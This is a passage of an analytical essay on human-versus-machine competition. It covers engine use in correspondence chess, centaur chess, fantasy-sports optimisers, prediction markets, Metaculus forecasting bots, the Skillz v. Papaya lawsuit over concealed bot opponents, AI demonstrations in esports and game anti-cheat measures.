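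An obvious alternative is a division without engines, which the ICCF's rules committee discussed in 2024–25. *Report of the Rules Director* (Doren, 2025) lists it among the ideas that failed to win majority support, and the ICCF's rules now require rated events to allow computers (ICCF, 2026). Doren doesn't explain the committee's reasons, but such a division would be very hard to police. Players who think about a move at home for a week can consult an engine at any time, and cameras couldn't monitor them throughout a game that can last two years.

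Allowing engines didn't stop people from cheating by hiding who was playing. After a complaint, Doren investigated for about two months and found six accounts whose real player wasn't the person named. The ICCF closed them all and now explicitly forbids holding several accounts under different names.

### Freestyle chess and the human partner

In freestyle chess, players could use engines during games played at close to normal tournament speed. This format is unrelated to Chess960, which is also called freestyle chess. People called a human and engine playing together a centaur. The idea became famous in 2005, when two American amateurs with three computers won an open freestyle event ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were skilled at running the programs, including deciding which one to trust when the programs disagreed.

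Regan, who devised the statistical test for cheating, later compared teams with engines playing alone in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He took 850 team performances from eight freestyle events held between 2005 and 2008, and the same number by engines from those years, and judged every move with Stockfish 4, a much later engine. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

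The second measure is probably closer to what wins games, since a player can often choose a different move from Stockfish's without weakening their position. But many of the engines had more thinking time than the freestyle teams, which makes the engines look better by comparison. A good human partner seems to have helped somewhat in those years, but not a great deal.

The advantage then faded. At a freestyle tournament in 2014, centaurs won 53 games and engines alone won 42, though these totals aren't adjusted for how many games each side played. In 2017, an engine called Zor, playing alone, won a similar event. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had championed centaurs in a 2013 book, wrote in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that for years engines had been so strong that a human choosing between them didn't help. Choosing had become useful again, he wrote,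 because the leading engines now work on different principles, but a program makes the choice.

People kept an advantage for longer when they had days to think. In 2017, Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, with a new 12th move that he had prepared before the game. The move appears to lose a piece, and the refutation comes only several moves later, beyond where a quick search would stop. In another game, engines of the time ranked highest a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning ending. He says this kind of success ended with the arrival of neural-network engines, which spread after 2018.

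Human partners stopped improving a chess engine's play at tournament speed sometime between 2014 and 2017, and in correspondence play a few years later. These dates are approximate because nobody ran a controlled experiment in which an engine alone had the same hardware and time as a team. Engines alone might have matched the teams earlier if the partner's wages had been spent on more computers.

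The largest series of freestyle tournaments ended in 2008, when the format's main sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, backed its last one. Teams could still compete with the engines then, but once the engines overtook them, nobody had a reason to revive the format. Human partners may stay useful for a similarly short time in the programming and hacking contests that now have divisions where AI is allowed.

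### Daily fantasy sports

Daily fantasy sports openly allow machine help in games played for money, unlike correspondence chess, where no player loses a deposit to a better engine. An entrant pays a fee and picks a team of real athletes. The site assigns each athlete a salary, and the team's total must fit under a cap, which is $50,000 on the American site DraftKings. The athletes' statistics in that day's matches determine the team's score. The site keeps a cut of the fees, often 10 to 15%, and pays the rest to the entrants with the best teams.

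Once someone has a forecast of each athlete's points, choosing the team is pure arithmetic. If athlete i has forecast pᵢ and salary sᵢ, the task is to

maximise Σpᵢxᵢ, subject to Σsᵢxᵢ ≤ 50,000

where xᵢ is 1 for an athlete on the team and 0 otherwise, with further limits on the number at each position. A home computer solves this in seconds, and the sites allow programs called optimisers that do it. Poker's line between study and play has no meaning here, because the whole decision takes place before the game.

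Skilled entrants could also submit hundreds of teams to one contest and use scripts to enter contests or edit entries automatically. If an athlete dropped out with an injury minutes before the start, a script could replace him in every team at once. In the first half of the 2015 baseball season, 1.3% of players took 91% of the profits, according to an analysis in Sports Business Journal. New York's attorney general found that 89.3% of DraftKings players had lost money over 2013 and 2014.

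Those figures reflect skill, money and software together, so they don't show the effect of software alone. But they alarmed the states. Massachusetts adopted rules in 2016 that barred scripts giving an unfair advantage and capped each person's entries at 150 or 3% of the field, whichever was smaller. The rules also required sites to mark highly experienced players and offer contests only for beginners. New York and other states passed similar laws.

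These rules allow optimisers but limit how many entries each player can hold. In a contest with 2,000 entries, for example, nobody can hold more than 60. That is sensible, because programs do most of their damage by taking many places at once, as they do in poker. The beginners' contests also restore some parity, though nothing stops a beginner from using an optimiser. The sites haven't published figures showing whether beginners lost money more slowly afterwards. After the Supreme Court allowed states to legalise sports betting in 2018, DraftKings and its rival FanDuel put most of their effort into that instead.

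### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both let programs trade and reward traders who keep offers standing for others to accept. They have good reason to want programs, because without someone always ready to buy and sell, an amateur who wanted to bet on an election might find nobody to trade with.

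No exchange publishes the share of profit that goes to automated traders, and outsiders can see accounts but not who or what runs them. Arbitrage profits give a rough lower bound on what automated traders earn. If the contracts on every possible winner of a race cost 97 cents together, a trader who buys all of them is certain to make 3 cents, because the winning contract pays $1. Such gaps often close within seconds, so the traders who profit from them are mostly programs. Saguillo and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that arbitrage on Polymarket earned about $40 million in the year to April 2025.

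Kalshi's prices have been accurate even though amateurs have lost money there. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, in *Makers and Takers* (2025), found that the prices predicted outcomes well and became more accurate as the event approached. They also found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. These contracts are long shots, like lottery tickets, and their buyers are probably mostly amateurs.

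Albert Kyle's 1985 model of informed trading explains how the two go together. Suppose the fair price of a contract typically differs from what the public believes by σ_v = 10 cents. Amateurs trade on hunches, and their combined orders typically come to σ_u = 1,000 contracts more on one side than the other. A market maker sees the total orders but not who placed them, and sets a price at which it breaks even on average. If N programs know the fair price and compete with each other, then

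amateurs' loss per round = σ_v × σ_u × √N/(N + 1)

share of the uncertainty left in the price = 1/(N + 1)

where uncertainty means the variance of the fair price around the market price.

| Programs that know the fair price | Amateurs' loss per round | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100% |
| 1 | $50 | 50% |
| 2 | $47 | 33% |
| 10 | $29 | 9% |

The first program makes the price much more accurate and costs the amateurs $50, which is exactly the program's profit because everyone else breaks even. Adding more programs makes the price more accurate still, and the amateurs lose less because competition among the programs reduces their combined profit. In the earlier poker example, by contrast, every additional winner left the losing players worse off.

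This result depends on all the programs having the same information. A program with news that nobody else has is always alone in the second row, and a steady stream of such programs would keep the amateurs' losses high. The model also assumes that amateurs trade at random, but Kalshi's long-shot buyers repeatedly make the same mistake, which programs can also profit from.

Prediction markets still depend on amateurs. If they all leave, the trading programs earn nothing and nobody has a reason to pay for information. A sponsor who wants the market's forecast can replace the amateurs' money with their own. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that does this with a known maximum loss. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the maximum loss is b × ln 2, where b is an amount the sponsor picks. With b at $100, the sponsor can lose at most about $69, however good the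 traders are.

### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a forecasting site, also gets accurate forecasts without taking money from amateurs. Its forecasters earn points for accurate probabilities and stake nothing, and any prize comes from the organiser or a sponsor. The Metaculus Cup is open to people and programs. In September 2026, AI systems took its top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before.

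Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points a question in spring 2025 and by 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) counts the 2026 result as a statistical tie. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 60%, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave it about 73%, and a lead of 0.26 points means they gave it 60.2%.

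An amateur in the Cup now has a smaller chance of a prize, but her money doesn't fund the machines' winnings. The sponsor gets forecasts about as good as those of ten professionals, probably for much less money.

These cases differ in whether the person paying would still be satisfied if no people took part. Another reader of Nickel's article thought correspondence chess had become unnecessary, because engine tournaments already do the same thing without human players. The thousand or so people who still enter presumably disagree, since they want to take part. Someone who buys forecasts wants the number, and would lose nothing if programs did all the forecasting. Fantasy sports and prediction markets are harder to place, because their amateurs pay to take part and their money also goes to the people running the programs.

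## What happens when the operator secretly supplies the machine opponents?

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company that runs solitaire, bingo and similar games for money, filled many of its tournaments with invented opponents from 2019 until at least November 2023. In solitaire, these opponents didn't actually play the game. When customers asked, the company told them they were playing other people.

### Solitaire for money

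In Solitaire Cash, Papaya's best-known app, strangers pay to play the same deal and the best scores win money. Other apps do the same with bingo, blackjack or pool. CTech's *The one game Papaya Gaming won't play*, an early profile of the company, reports that most tournaments had prize pools of $1 to $5 and that 95% of customers were American.

Skillz, an American company, opened the first platform of this kind in 2012 and usually matches two players against each other. Papaya arrived in 2019 with more players per contest and bigger prizes. Papaya says a user typically faces between five and twenty opponents, according to Tushnet (2025), *game spat expands beyond false advertising to TM and (c)*.

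An entrant sees only her opponents' names and scores, and only after the tournament ends, so the operator can fake an opponent by making up a name and a score. A poker bot, by contrast, has to make believable decisions for hours in front of people who may be keeping records.

### The empty-seat problem

A new app that offers five entry fees and sorts players into ten skill levels has 50 separate queues. If 500 people an hour want to play, each queue gets an average of ten. The first entrant then waits about six minutes for an opponent in a two-player match, or nearly two hours for a 20-player tournament to fill. Few people will wait that long to win a dollar, and if they leave, the queues get even slower. Skillz had spent heavily on advertising to get past this stage. According to law professor Tushnet's account of the final judgment, *false advertising in online games leads to over $700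 million award*, large American companies that considered competing with Skillz decided not to.

Papaya filled empty seats with what its documents called liquidity bots. One document says that tournaments should end quickly so that players can spend their winnings on entering more. *Skillz v. Papaya*, an Israeli law firm's summary on dwo.co.il, describes how a tournament that appeared to have 20 entrants could consist of one customer and 19 bots. Bots appeared in about 90% of Papaya's cash tournaments in early 2021, and still in about half just before the company stopped using them.

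A survey that Skillz later commissioned for its lawsuit gives some idea of how much a wait matters. It asked 500 people how they would react to learning that some of their opponents in money games were bots. As a control, it also asked how they would react to waiting an hour for their results.

| Reaction | Some opponents are bots | One-hour wait for results |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stop (asked if they would stop) | 66.8% | 54.8% |
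| Unlikely to continue (asked if they would continue) | 51.2% | 40.8% |

dwo.co.il quotes the 66.8% on its own, which makes bots look uniquely repellent. They put off only 10 to 12 percentage points more people than an hour's delay did. (What people say they would do in a survey is also a weak guide to what they do.) An operator with too few customers therefore seems to lose players either way, unless it uses bots and hides them.

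### Deciding who wins

Papaya used its second kind of bot, the tailored bot, to set where a particular customer would finish. Tushnet reports that the bots were scores assigned by Papaya's algorithms, with no artificial intelligence behind them. To make a customer finish third of 20, the algorithm needs two scores above hers and 17 below. Every other entrant in these tournaments was a bot, because a second customer's score might have changed the result.

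Papaya used tailored bots in over 630 million of the 2.6 billion tournaments it ran from 2021 to 2024, about a quarter. More than half of its customers played in at least one tournament that Papaya had set up for them to lose, and more than 7.3 million played in at least one set up for them to win. Papaya might let a customer on a losing streak win to keep her playing.

Suppose 20 people pay $1 each to enter a contest, the operator keeps $3, and the winner gets $17. If the operator instead enters one customer against 19 bots, which pay nothing, it collects only $1 in entry fees.

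| Entrants | Fees collected | Operator's result if a customer wins | Operator's result if a bot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | $20 | +$3 | |
| 1 person, 19 bots | $1 | −$16 | +$1 |

In the first row, the operator doesn't care who wins. In the second, it earns an average of 1 − 17p dollars per game, where p is the customer's chance of winning. If p is 1 in 20, as it would be for an average player against human opponents, the operator keeps 15 cents, the same cut per customer as in the honest game. If p is 1 in 25, it keeps 32 cents, and if p is zero, it keeps the whole dollar.

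Papaya argued in court that it made less money from tournaments with bots, since bots pay no entry fees, and its experts concluded that the bots had increased the total prize money customers received. Both points could be true. In the example, the operator makes at most $1 from a game with bots instead of $3, and a young company might well let newcomers win more than their share to keep them. But the operator would still gain or lose money depending on who won each game, and Papaya's website told players that it had "no vested interest in who wins or loses".

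Papaya advertised that it had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes, but it paid people only about $2 billion of that. Skillz estimated in court that $4.5 billion had been stolen from tournaments, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud*. Players can't have lost that much, because bots paid no fees and much of the prize money they "won" never existed. Players lost the difference between their results and what they would have won against real people at their own level, which is a much smaller sum and harder to calculate.

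### "We do not use bots"

Between 2021 and 2023 many customers asked whether their opponents were real, and Papaya assured them more than 200 times that it did not use bots. The fullest account of these exchanges is a New York federal judge's October 2025 ruling in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd.* (Cote, 2025). Papaya instructed staff to pass any complaint that mentioned "bot" or "AI" to management. It closed the accounts of two players who voiced suspicions, one because, in the words of its chief technology officer, the player "smells like trouble". It also removed posts about bots from its Facebook group.

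When distrust grew, executives made the bots' profiles look more human. One employee wrote that the margin of the bots' wins "should be smaller and less obvious to our players". Closer defeats may also have benefited Papaya in another way. The League of Legends study found that losers were more likely to play again after a suspenseful match, and a company that assigns the scores can make every match suspenseful.

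Customers who suspected they were playing bots had few ways to check. According to Skillz's complaint, as summarised in Tushnet's *"fair and skill-based" may falsely imply absence of bots in online gaming*, Papaya's app had no chat between players and no way to look up an opponent's past games. Skillz had more resources. Its chief executive, Andrew Paradise, told GamesBeat that he became suspicious when a new company kept outbidding Skillz for advertising. Skillz then paid a market research firm to test rival apps.

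### Skill, chance and the house

American states generally allow contests of skill for money and restrict or ban gambling, so a cash-game app needs its games to count as contests of skill. Many states classify a game by whether skill or chance has more influence on the result. New York's test is stricter. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, a game is a contest of chance there if the outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even if skill matters too. Staking something of value on a future event outside one's control or influence also counts as gambling in New York.

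Some solitaire deals are easier than others, so giving every entrant the same deck removes most of the luck from the comparison. Adding a liquidity bot with a plausible score doesn't necessarily bring that luck back, because a better player still beats more of the bots. One of Papaya's experts concluded that skill had played a greater role than chance in the company's tournaments whether or not bots took part.

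That defence fails for a tailored tournament. If the algorithm is set to place a customer fourth, she finishes fourth however well she plays. The result is outside her influence, which fits the second part of New York's definition, even though it isn't chance in the way that a roll of the dice is. The operator's role changes too. Cote explained that a skill-gaming platform is supposed to collect the same revenue whoever wins, while a gambling platform has a stake in the results.

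No court has ruled that Papaya's games were gambling. Cote wrote only that if Papaya had disclosed the bots, it might have faced gambling regulation and taxes and might have lost access to app stores and payment processors. Papaya had certified to those companies that gambling laws probably didn't cover its games, without mentioning bots. Perkins Coie suggests that the jury accepted the gambling theory, but the jury decided a false advertising claim.

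Regulators have gone further in a few places. The Michigan Gaming Control Board told Papaya in a 2024 cease-and-desist letter that Solitaire Cash and three of its other games were illegal gambling, according to GamblingHarm.org's *'Solitaire Cash' App Used And Covered Up Bots On Platform, Judge Says*. In India, the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, arrested the founders of the gaming app WinZO in November 2025 and alleged that customers had unknowingly played against software for money. India's parliament had already voted that August to ban online games for money, whether of skill or of chance. Such a ban protects players from secret bots but also closes apps that don't use them.

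### Skillz v. Papaya

Skillz had already sued another rival, AviaGames, alleging that it too passed off bots as people. Skillz won $42 million for the copying of its technology, and the companies then settled for $80 million without a verdict on the bot allegation.

In March 2024 Skillz sued Papaya under a New York law on deceptive practices and the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue rivals for false advertising. Skillz had to show that Papaya's claims were false, mattered to customers and had cost Skillz business. Papaya asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. It argued that it had never advertised that its games had no bots, that words such as "fair" and "players" have several meanings, and that bots are so common in the industry that customers expect them. It blamed the 200 denials on a mistake by its customer support contractor. Its executives invoked their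 constitutional right to remain silent.

Cote rejected the request on 27 October 2025. By then nobody disputed that Papaya had used bots, and she ruled that a jury could find its advertising literally false. Another survey for Skillz suggested that customers didn't automatically expect bots. In it, 60% of 400 players believed the game had only human entrants after reading a description assembled from Papaya's own statements. The figure was 45.8% after watching one of Papaya's video advertisements, which is weaker support.

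Papaya also tried to show that Skillz had done the same thing, but failed for lack of evidence (Tushnet, 2025, *once again, injury requirement defeats a false advertising claimant*). Cote found that people who lost on Skillz had lost to other people.

On 23 April 2026 the jury found for Skillz on all its claims. By then most of the argument was about money, and the trial produced several figures.

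| Amount | What it measures | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| $637.5 million | Fall in Skillz's value as a company, by its expert's estimate | The jury awarded about two thirds |
| $420 million | The jury's award of damages | Gave way to the $719 million |
| $652.6 million | What Papaya saved on attracting customers | Advisory finding, not used |
| $719 million | Papaya's extra profit from the deception | The judge ordered Papaya to pay it in July 2026 |

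Skillz couldn't collect both damages and disgorgement, an order that a company hand over its wrongful profits, because both compensate for the same injury. Cote refused to double the $719 million but added about $10 million for legal fees.

The $719 million comes from a fairly crude calculation. Skillz had spent 2.1 times as much as Papaya to attract each paying user at a similar stage of growth. Its expert attributed the whole difference to bots and divided Papaya's yearly growth rates by 2.1, which turned 100% growth into 48%. Papaya objected that better apps, social media strategy and loyalty programmes might also explain the difference. Cote let the jury weigh that objection, and the jury seems to have accepted the figure in full. Skillz's revenue did fall sharply, from $384 million to $152 million in two years, while Papaya's rose from $163 million to $461 million.

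Papaya's expert testified that the number of tournaments fell by only 20% after the company switched off its bots. Cote took this as a sign that Papaya was still benefiting from customers it had won by deception. It could also mean that many customers liked the app for other reasons. Both could be true, because bots are most useful to an app with few customers, and by late 2023 Papaya had millions.

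Papaya said in July that it was preparing an appeal (CTech, *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute*), which it expects to take years. No appeal court had ruled by early December 2026. Oriel Bachar, one of Papaya's founders, has since defended the use of non-human players as a common industry tactic in an interview with the Israeli newspaper Globes (וייזברג, 2026, *מייסד פאפאיה גיימינג נלחם על האימפריה*).

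### Would a label have been enough?

The case didn't make bots illegal. Cote ruled early on that the issue was whether Papaya had misled consumers about the bots, not whether the bots were unfair. When Skillz asked her in July 2026 to ban Papaya from using them, she refused for the same reason. An operator that labels its bots would therefore be hard to hold liable for deceiving players about them.

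Labelled bots can also be popular, as the ones on Lichess are, but those games are free and the bots really play chess. In a game for money, a label tells players that they face a bot, but the operator can still control its score. If the operator sets that score for its own benefit, the game is much like a slot machine with a solitaire theme. Casinos can legally offer those under licence, with regulators checking the odds, but they can't call them contests of skill. Papaya argued that damages should be calculated as if it had kept the bots and described them honestly. Cote replied that Papaya couldn't have done this, because payment companies wouldn't have served it and customers wouldn't have wanted to play.

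An honest version for cash games would need at least two further rules. The bot's score would have to be set before the customer starts, for example by using a score a real person once made with the same deck. The operator would also have to give any prizes the bots win to other players. In the 20-seat example, it would then collect $1 and always pay out $17, a loss of $16 a game. In a two-player match with a $1 fee and a $1.70 prize, it would lose only 70 cents. A new company might accept such losses as a marketing cost until enough people joined, but only with small fields. Papaya's concealed bots gave it large fields at almost no cost, so an honest competitor would have had trouble keeping up.

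### A rival's lawsuit as a remedy

Skillz was better placed to sue Papaya than individual players were. A player who loses a few dollars has little reason to sue and no means of proving that her opponents were fake. Skillz had lost hundreds of millions in revenue, knew the business, and could afford years of litigation against a company that, by the judge's account, obstructed the production of evidence throughout. Its lawsuit made Papaya's internal documents public, so regulators and players' lawyers can now use them.

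But Papaya stopped using bots months before Skillz sued, so the suit didn't end the practice, although the earlier case against AviaGames may have encouraged Papaya to stop. The defence Papaya tried against Skillz also points to a weakness in relying on competitors to sue, since a company that secretly uses bots can hardly sue a rival for the same thing. If every operator used them, as Bachar's defence comes close to implying, competitors would have no reason to expose one another. Skillz has also sued another company, Voodoo.

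Law360's *Papaya Gaming Files Ch. 15 To Shield Against $719M Verdict* reports that Papaya sought protection from a Delaware bankruptcy court the week after the judgment, and that an Israeli court also paused collection of the money. In October the Delaware judge barred Papaya from moving money out of its American accounts, apart from certain routine payments that it must fund in advance from abroad. She found that it had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026). On 17 November a Tel Aviv court considered a new repayment plan, which Skillz opposes. The judge put great weight on keeping Papaya in business and told Skillz to propose a concrete alternative, according to שפיר's *תרנגולת שמטילה ביצי זהב* (Globes, 2026).

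Papaya is still worth a good deal because most of its customers have stayed. One of its valuation experts put its equity at about $1.29 billion at the end of August 2026. In theory, players who can't tell honest operators from dishonest ones should leave, but many of Papaya's players may never have heard about the bots. Skillz asked the court to make Papaya show every user a notice about the bots for six months. Cote refused, partly because she couldn't tell how many current users had seen the false advertising, and partly because the notice would have promoted Skillz.

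None of the $719 million goes to players. Divided among the roughly 11 million people who used Papaya's platform between 2021 and 2024, it would come to about $65 each. Poker rooms have to work out which accounts were bots before they can refund the victims. But Papaya assigned the scores itself, so its records, if it has kept them, should show which tournaments it arranged for a customer to lose. Players could sue for refunds on that basis, or a regulator could demand them. At least one player has brought a class action over the bots, and Perkins Coie expects the verdict to encourage more.

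## How do esports keep competition human?

Papaya hid its bots, but some video-game publishers openly put programs into their matches. Epic Games announced in 2019 that it would add bots to Fortnite, a shooting game with up to 100 players a match, partly to give beginners opponents they could beat. Fortnite is free to enter, so players don't lose money to the bots. Bots are less acceptable in ranked play and tournaments, where people care who beat them and how. Programs strong enough to beat champions have done esports no visible harm since they appeared in 2019, while much simpler programs that help people cheat have caused far more trouble.

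### The 2019 demonstrations

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI Five, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself for ten months, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) lists the differences from the normal game. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules made some of OpenAI Five's decisions, such as the order in which its heroes bought items.

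The program also got its information directly from the game instead of from a screen. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers covering everything its team could see, whereas a person has to click around the map to find the same information. It acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, so it responded to an event after five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. The average was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person.

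Five days after the match, OpenAI let the public play the program. It won all but 42 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, or 44%, sometimes as soon as both sides had picked their heroes. Its win rate was still 99.0% without those games. People also quit hopeless games against each other, and a few probably lost their connection, so there is no proper baseline for the 44%. Still, the players had volunteered for a free four-day event, and many didn't care to finish.

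An early version of AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the one-on-one war game StarCraft II, beat the Polish professional Grzegorz Komincz five times in a row. He then beat a later version in front of tens of thousands of esports fans, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. The early version could see the whole visible map at once, while the later one had to move a camera as people do and had trained for less time. By October 2019 AlphaStar was playing on the game's official server, using the same maps and conditions as people, and Google DeepMind (2019) reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races, but the best professionals were still ahead of it.

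Reaction speed complicates all of these results. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes programs for a fighting game that reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for people. When the researchers delayed the programs' actions, performance dropped sharply at delays of around 6 to 10 frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds. *At Human Speed* (2018) overcame much of this problem by training a program to predict what the game would look like once its action took effect. The program could then challenge world-class players while reacting at human-like speed.

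| Program | Game | What the program received | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smash Bros. programs, 2017 | Fighting game | Game data | 33 ms reactions | Beat professionals |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Dota 2, reduced | Game data for everything its team could see | 217 ms reactions | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | StarCraft II | Game data, through a movable camera | Capped rate of actions | Above 99.8% of active players |
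| Grok 5 (proposed) | League of Legends | A camera pointed at a monitor | No faster than a person | No match reported |

Even careful researchers can't make a contest between people and programs completely fair. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that programs in a team game took 258 milliseconds on average to act against an opponent who had just appeared, while people took 559. The researchers expected a level playing field to remain hard to arrange in action games.

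### The Grok 5 match

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match that would answer most of these objections. He wanted Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. Under his conditions, as reported by GameRevolution, Grok could watch the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and could not react or click faster than a human. This would rule out the data feed and fast reactions that the earlier programs had. Musk also said that Grok 5 could learn any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, whereas OpenAI Five had needed ten months of training on a single game.

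T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, accepted the challenge the same week. A co-founder of Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends, replied "Let's Discuss", according to Sheep Esports, but nobody had set a date or a line-up. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that xAI expected to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026.

The match does not seem to have taken place by early December 2026, and there is no sign of Grok 5. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now releases the Grok models, and the newest appears to be Grok 4.7. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its launch in September. So the best evidence on how programs fare against champions in the big team esports is still from 2019, and it comes from a restricted version of the game. That result is a poor guide to what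 today's models could do if a laboratory spent a year on the problem, and laboratories seem to have mostly lost interest since then.

### Cheats that aim instead of thinking

Someone cheating at chess needs to know which move to make, and help with a few moves a game may be enough. Someone cheating in a shooting game usually knows what to do already, and the software helps him aim or react faster than his opponent. Other cheats reveal hidden information, such as where opponents are standing behind a wall. Neither kind of shooting-game cheat requires a program that plays the game well, which is why aiming cheats were already common in the late 1990s, some twenty years before OpenAI Five.

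Faster reactions can also change the game. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a simplified fighting game for testing AI programs, lets researchers set the delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. With no delay, the programs relied purely on reaction. With a longer delay, they had to predict what the opponent would do, and with a very long one they played almost at random. Much of the interest of a fighting game comes from attacks that people can't quite react to and have to guess. A player with machine reflexes doesn't have to guess, so an opponent's bluffs stop working.

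A cheat has to help the player within a fraction of a second, hundreds of times a match, so most cheats have connected directly to the game. That leaves traces on the player's computer, where publishers look for them.

Each cheat in a team game also affects more people. Suppose 0.5% of players cheat, about the share of active accounts that Chess.com closed in January 2026. An honest chess player then faces a cheat in one game in 200. In a match of ten people, the chance that at least one of the other nine is cheating is 1 − 0.995⁹, or 4.4%. In a match of 100 it is 39%. Cheats rise in the ratings, as they do in chess, so the best honest players meet the most of them.

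### Defences on the player's computer

The most thorough anti-cheat programs run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they have more access to the machine than ordinary software does. Riot's Vanguard starts when the computer does, so that a cheat can't load first and hide. Riot introduced it with the shooting game Valorant in 2020 and extended it to League of Legends in May 2024. Shortly before that extension, Riot wrote that at times more than one League match in 15 worldwide had included a cheat (about 0.7% of players, if cheats were spread evenly over matches of ten). A few months afterwards, it put the share of ranked games with a cheat below 1%. Riot is reporting on its own product, and its figures can't include cheats it failed to notice, but the drop is large.

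Anti-cheat software intrudes on players' privacy and sometimes weakens their security. In 2013 the American league ESEA admitted that its anti-cheat program had been mining bitcoin on customers' computers, which it blamed on an employee. In 2022 security researchers found criminals using a component of one game's anti-cheat software to switch off antivirus programs, even on computers without the game installed. Anti-cheat requirements also exclude some players. When Battlefield 6 came out in 2025, it required a start-up security setting called Secure Boot, which shut out some people with older machines. The anti-cheat program Vanguard doesn't run on Linux.

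Publishers can also counter cheating from their own servers, without touching the player's machine. Valorant's server, for example, withholds an opponent's position until that opponent is about to come into view, so a program that shows opponents through walls reveals little. The server has to send the position slightly early, or opponents would appear suddenly on slow connections. Chess has no equivalent defence, because both players can see the whole board.

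Servers can also examine how people play, much as chess sites compare players' moves with an engine's. Valve, which publishes Counter-Strike, trained a program to spot cheating from players' aim and had juries of experienced players review the cases it flagged. In 2018 Valve reported that the juries convicted in 80–95% of those cases, compared with 15–30% of cases reported by other players. But cheaters can turn their software down until they look like talented humans, and then it takes many matches to detect them.

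After banning a cheater, a publisher has to stop them from returning with a new account. With a hardware ban, the publisher records identifiers from parts of the computer and blocks any new account on the same machine. Cheaters buy software that disguises these identifiers, and an honest person who buys a banned computer second-hand inherits the ban. Identity checks would be harder to evade, but most publishers don't want to require them of newcomers to a free game.

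A newer kind of cheat could weaken much of this. It uses image recognition on the screen's picture to control the player's aim, without touching the game's memory. A version of Grok 5 that met Musk's conditions would be a more capable form of the same thing. If a program could play League of Legends at T1's level using only a camera and human-speed clicks, anti-cheat software would find very little on an account run by that program, and open ranked play would have the same bot problem as poker.

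### What raises the price of a cheat

In 2024 Sam Collins and colleagues at the University of Birmingham published a study of 80 websites that sell cheats. They estimated that the sites together took between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year from 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month, or about $35 a month per buyer at either end of the range. Cheats cost more for games with stronger defences, which the researchers took as a sign that the defences work. The price of cheats is probably a better measure than the number of bans, which can rise either because a publisher caught more cheaters or because more people cheated.

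Faster bans make cheating more expensive. In a rough calculation, someone who pays $35 a month for a cheat and plays 40 hours a month spends 88 cents an hour on it. If a replacement account costs $15, a ban after 100 hours adds 15 cents an hour, while a ban after five hours adds $3 an hour. In a free game where a new account costs nothing, bans add almost nothing unless they apply to the player's hardware.

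Publishers often delay bans and issue them in waves so that cheat sellers can't work out which change led to detection. This makes cheats harder to repair, but cheaters spoil more matches before they are banned.

Publishers also go after people who sell cheating software. In 2021 Chinese police, working with the games company Tencent, broke up a group that had earned about $76 million from selling cheats. In 2024 an American court ordered the cheat seller EngineOwning to pay Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, about $14.5 million. EngineOwning hadn't defended the case, and the money may be hard to collect because the seller is abroad.

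### Arenas, and everyone else

Organisers of top esports events can prevent most cheating by bringing the players to one place, supplying the computers, checking the mice and keyboards, and putting referees behind the chairs. A big final has only ten players on stage at a time, so this supervision costs little compared with the sponsorship it protects, which depends on the audience believing the result.

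In-person supervision isn't perfect. In 2018 officials at a Counter-Strike final in Shanghai caught an Indian player, Nikhil Kumawat, running a cheat on his computer, and he got a five-year ban. In 2020 the Esports Integrity Commission sanctioned 37 Counter-Strike coaches who, without any cheating software, had exploited a bug that let them see parts of the map they shouldn't have. But few people try to cheat in person, because they would have to do it in front of witnesses.

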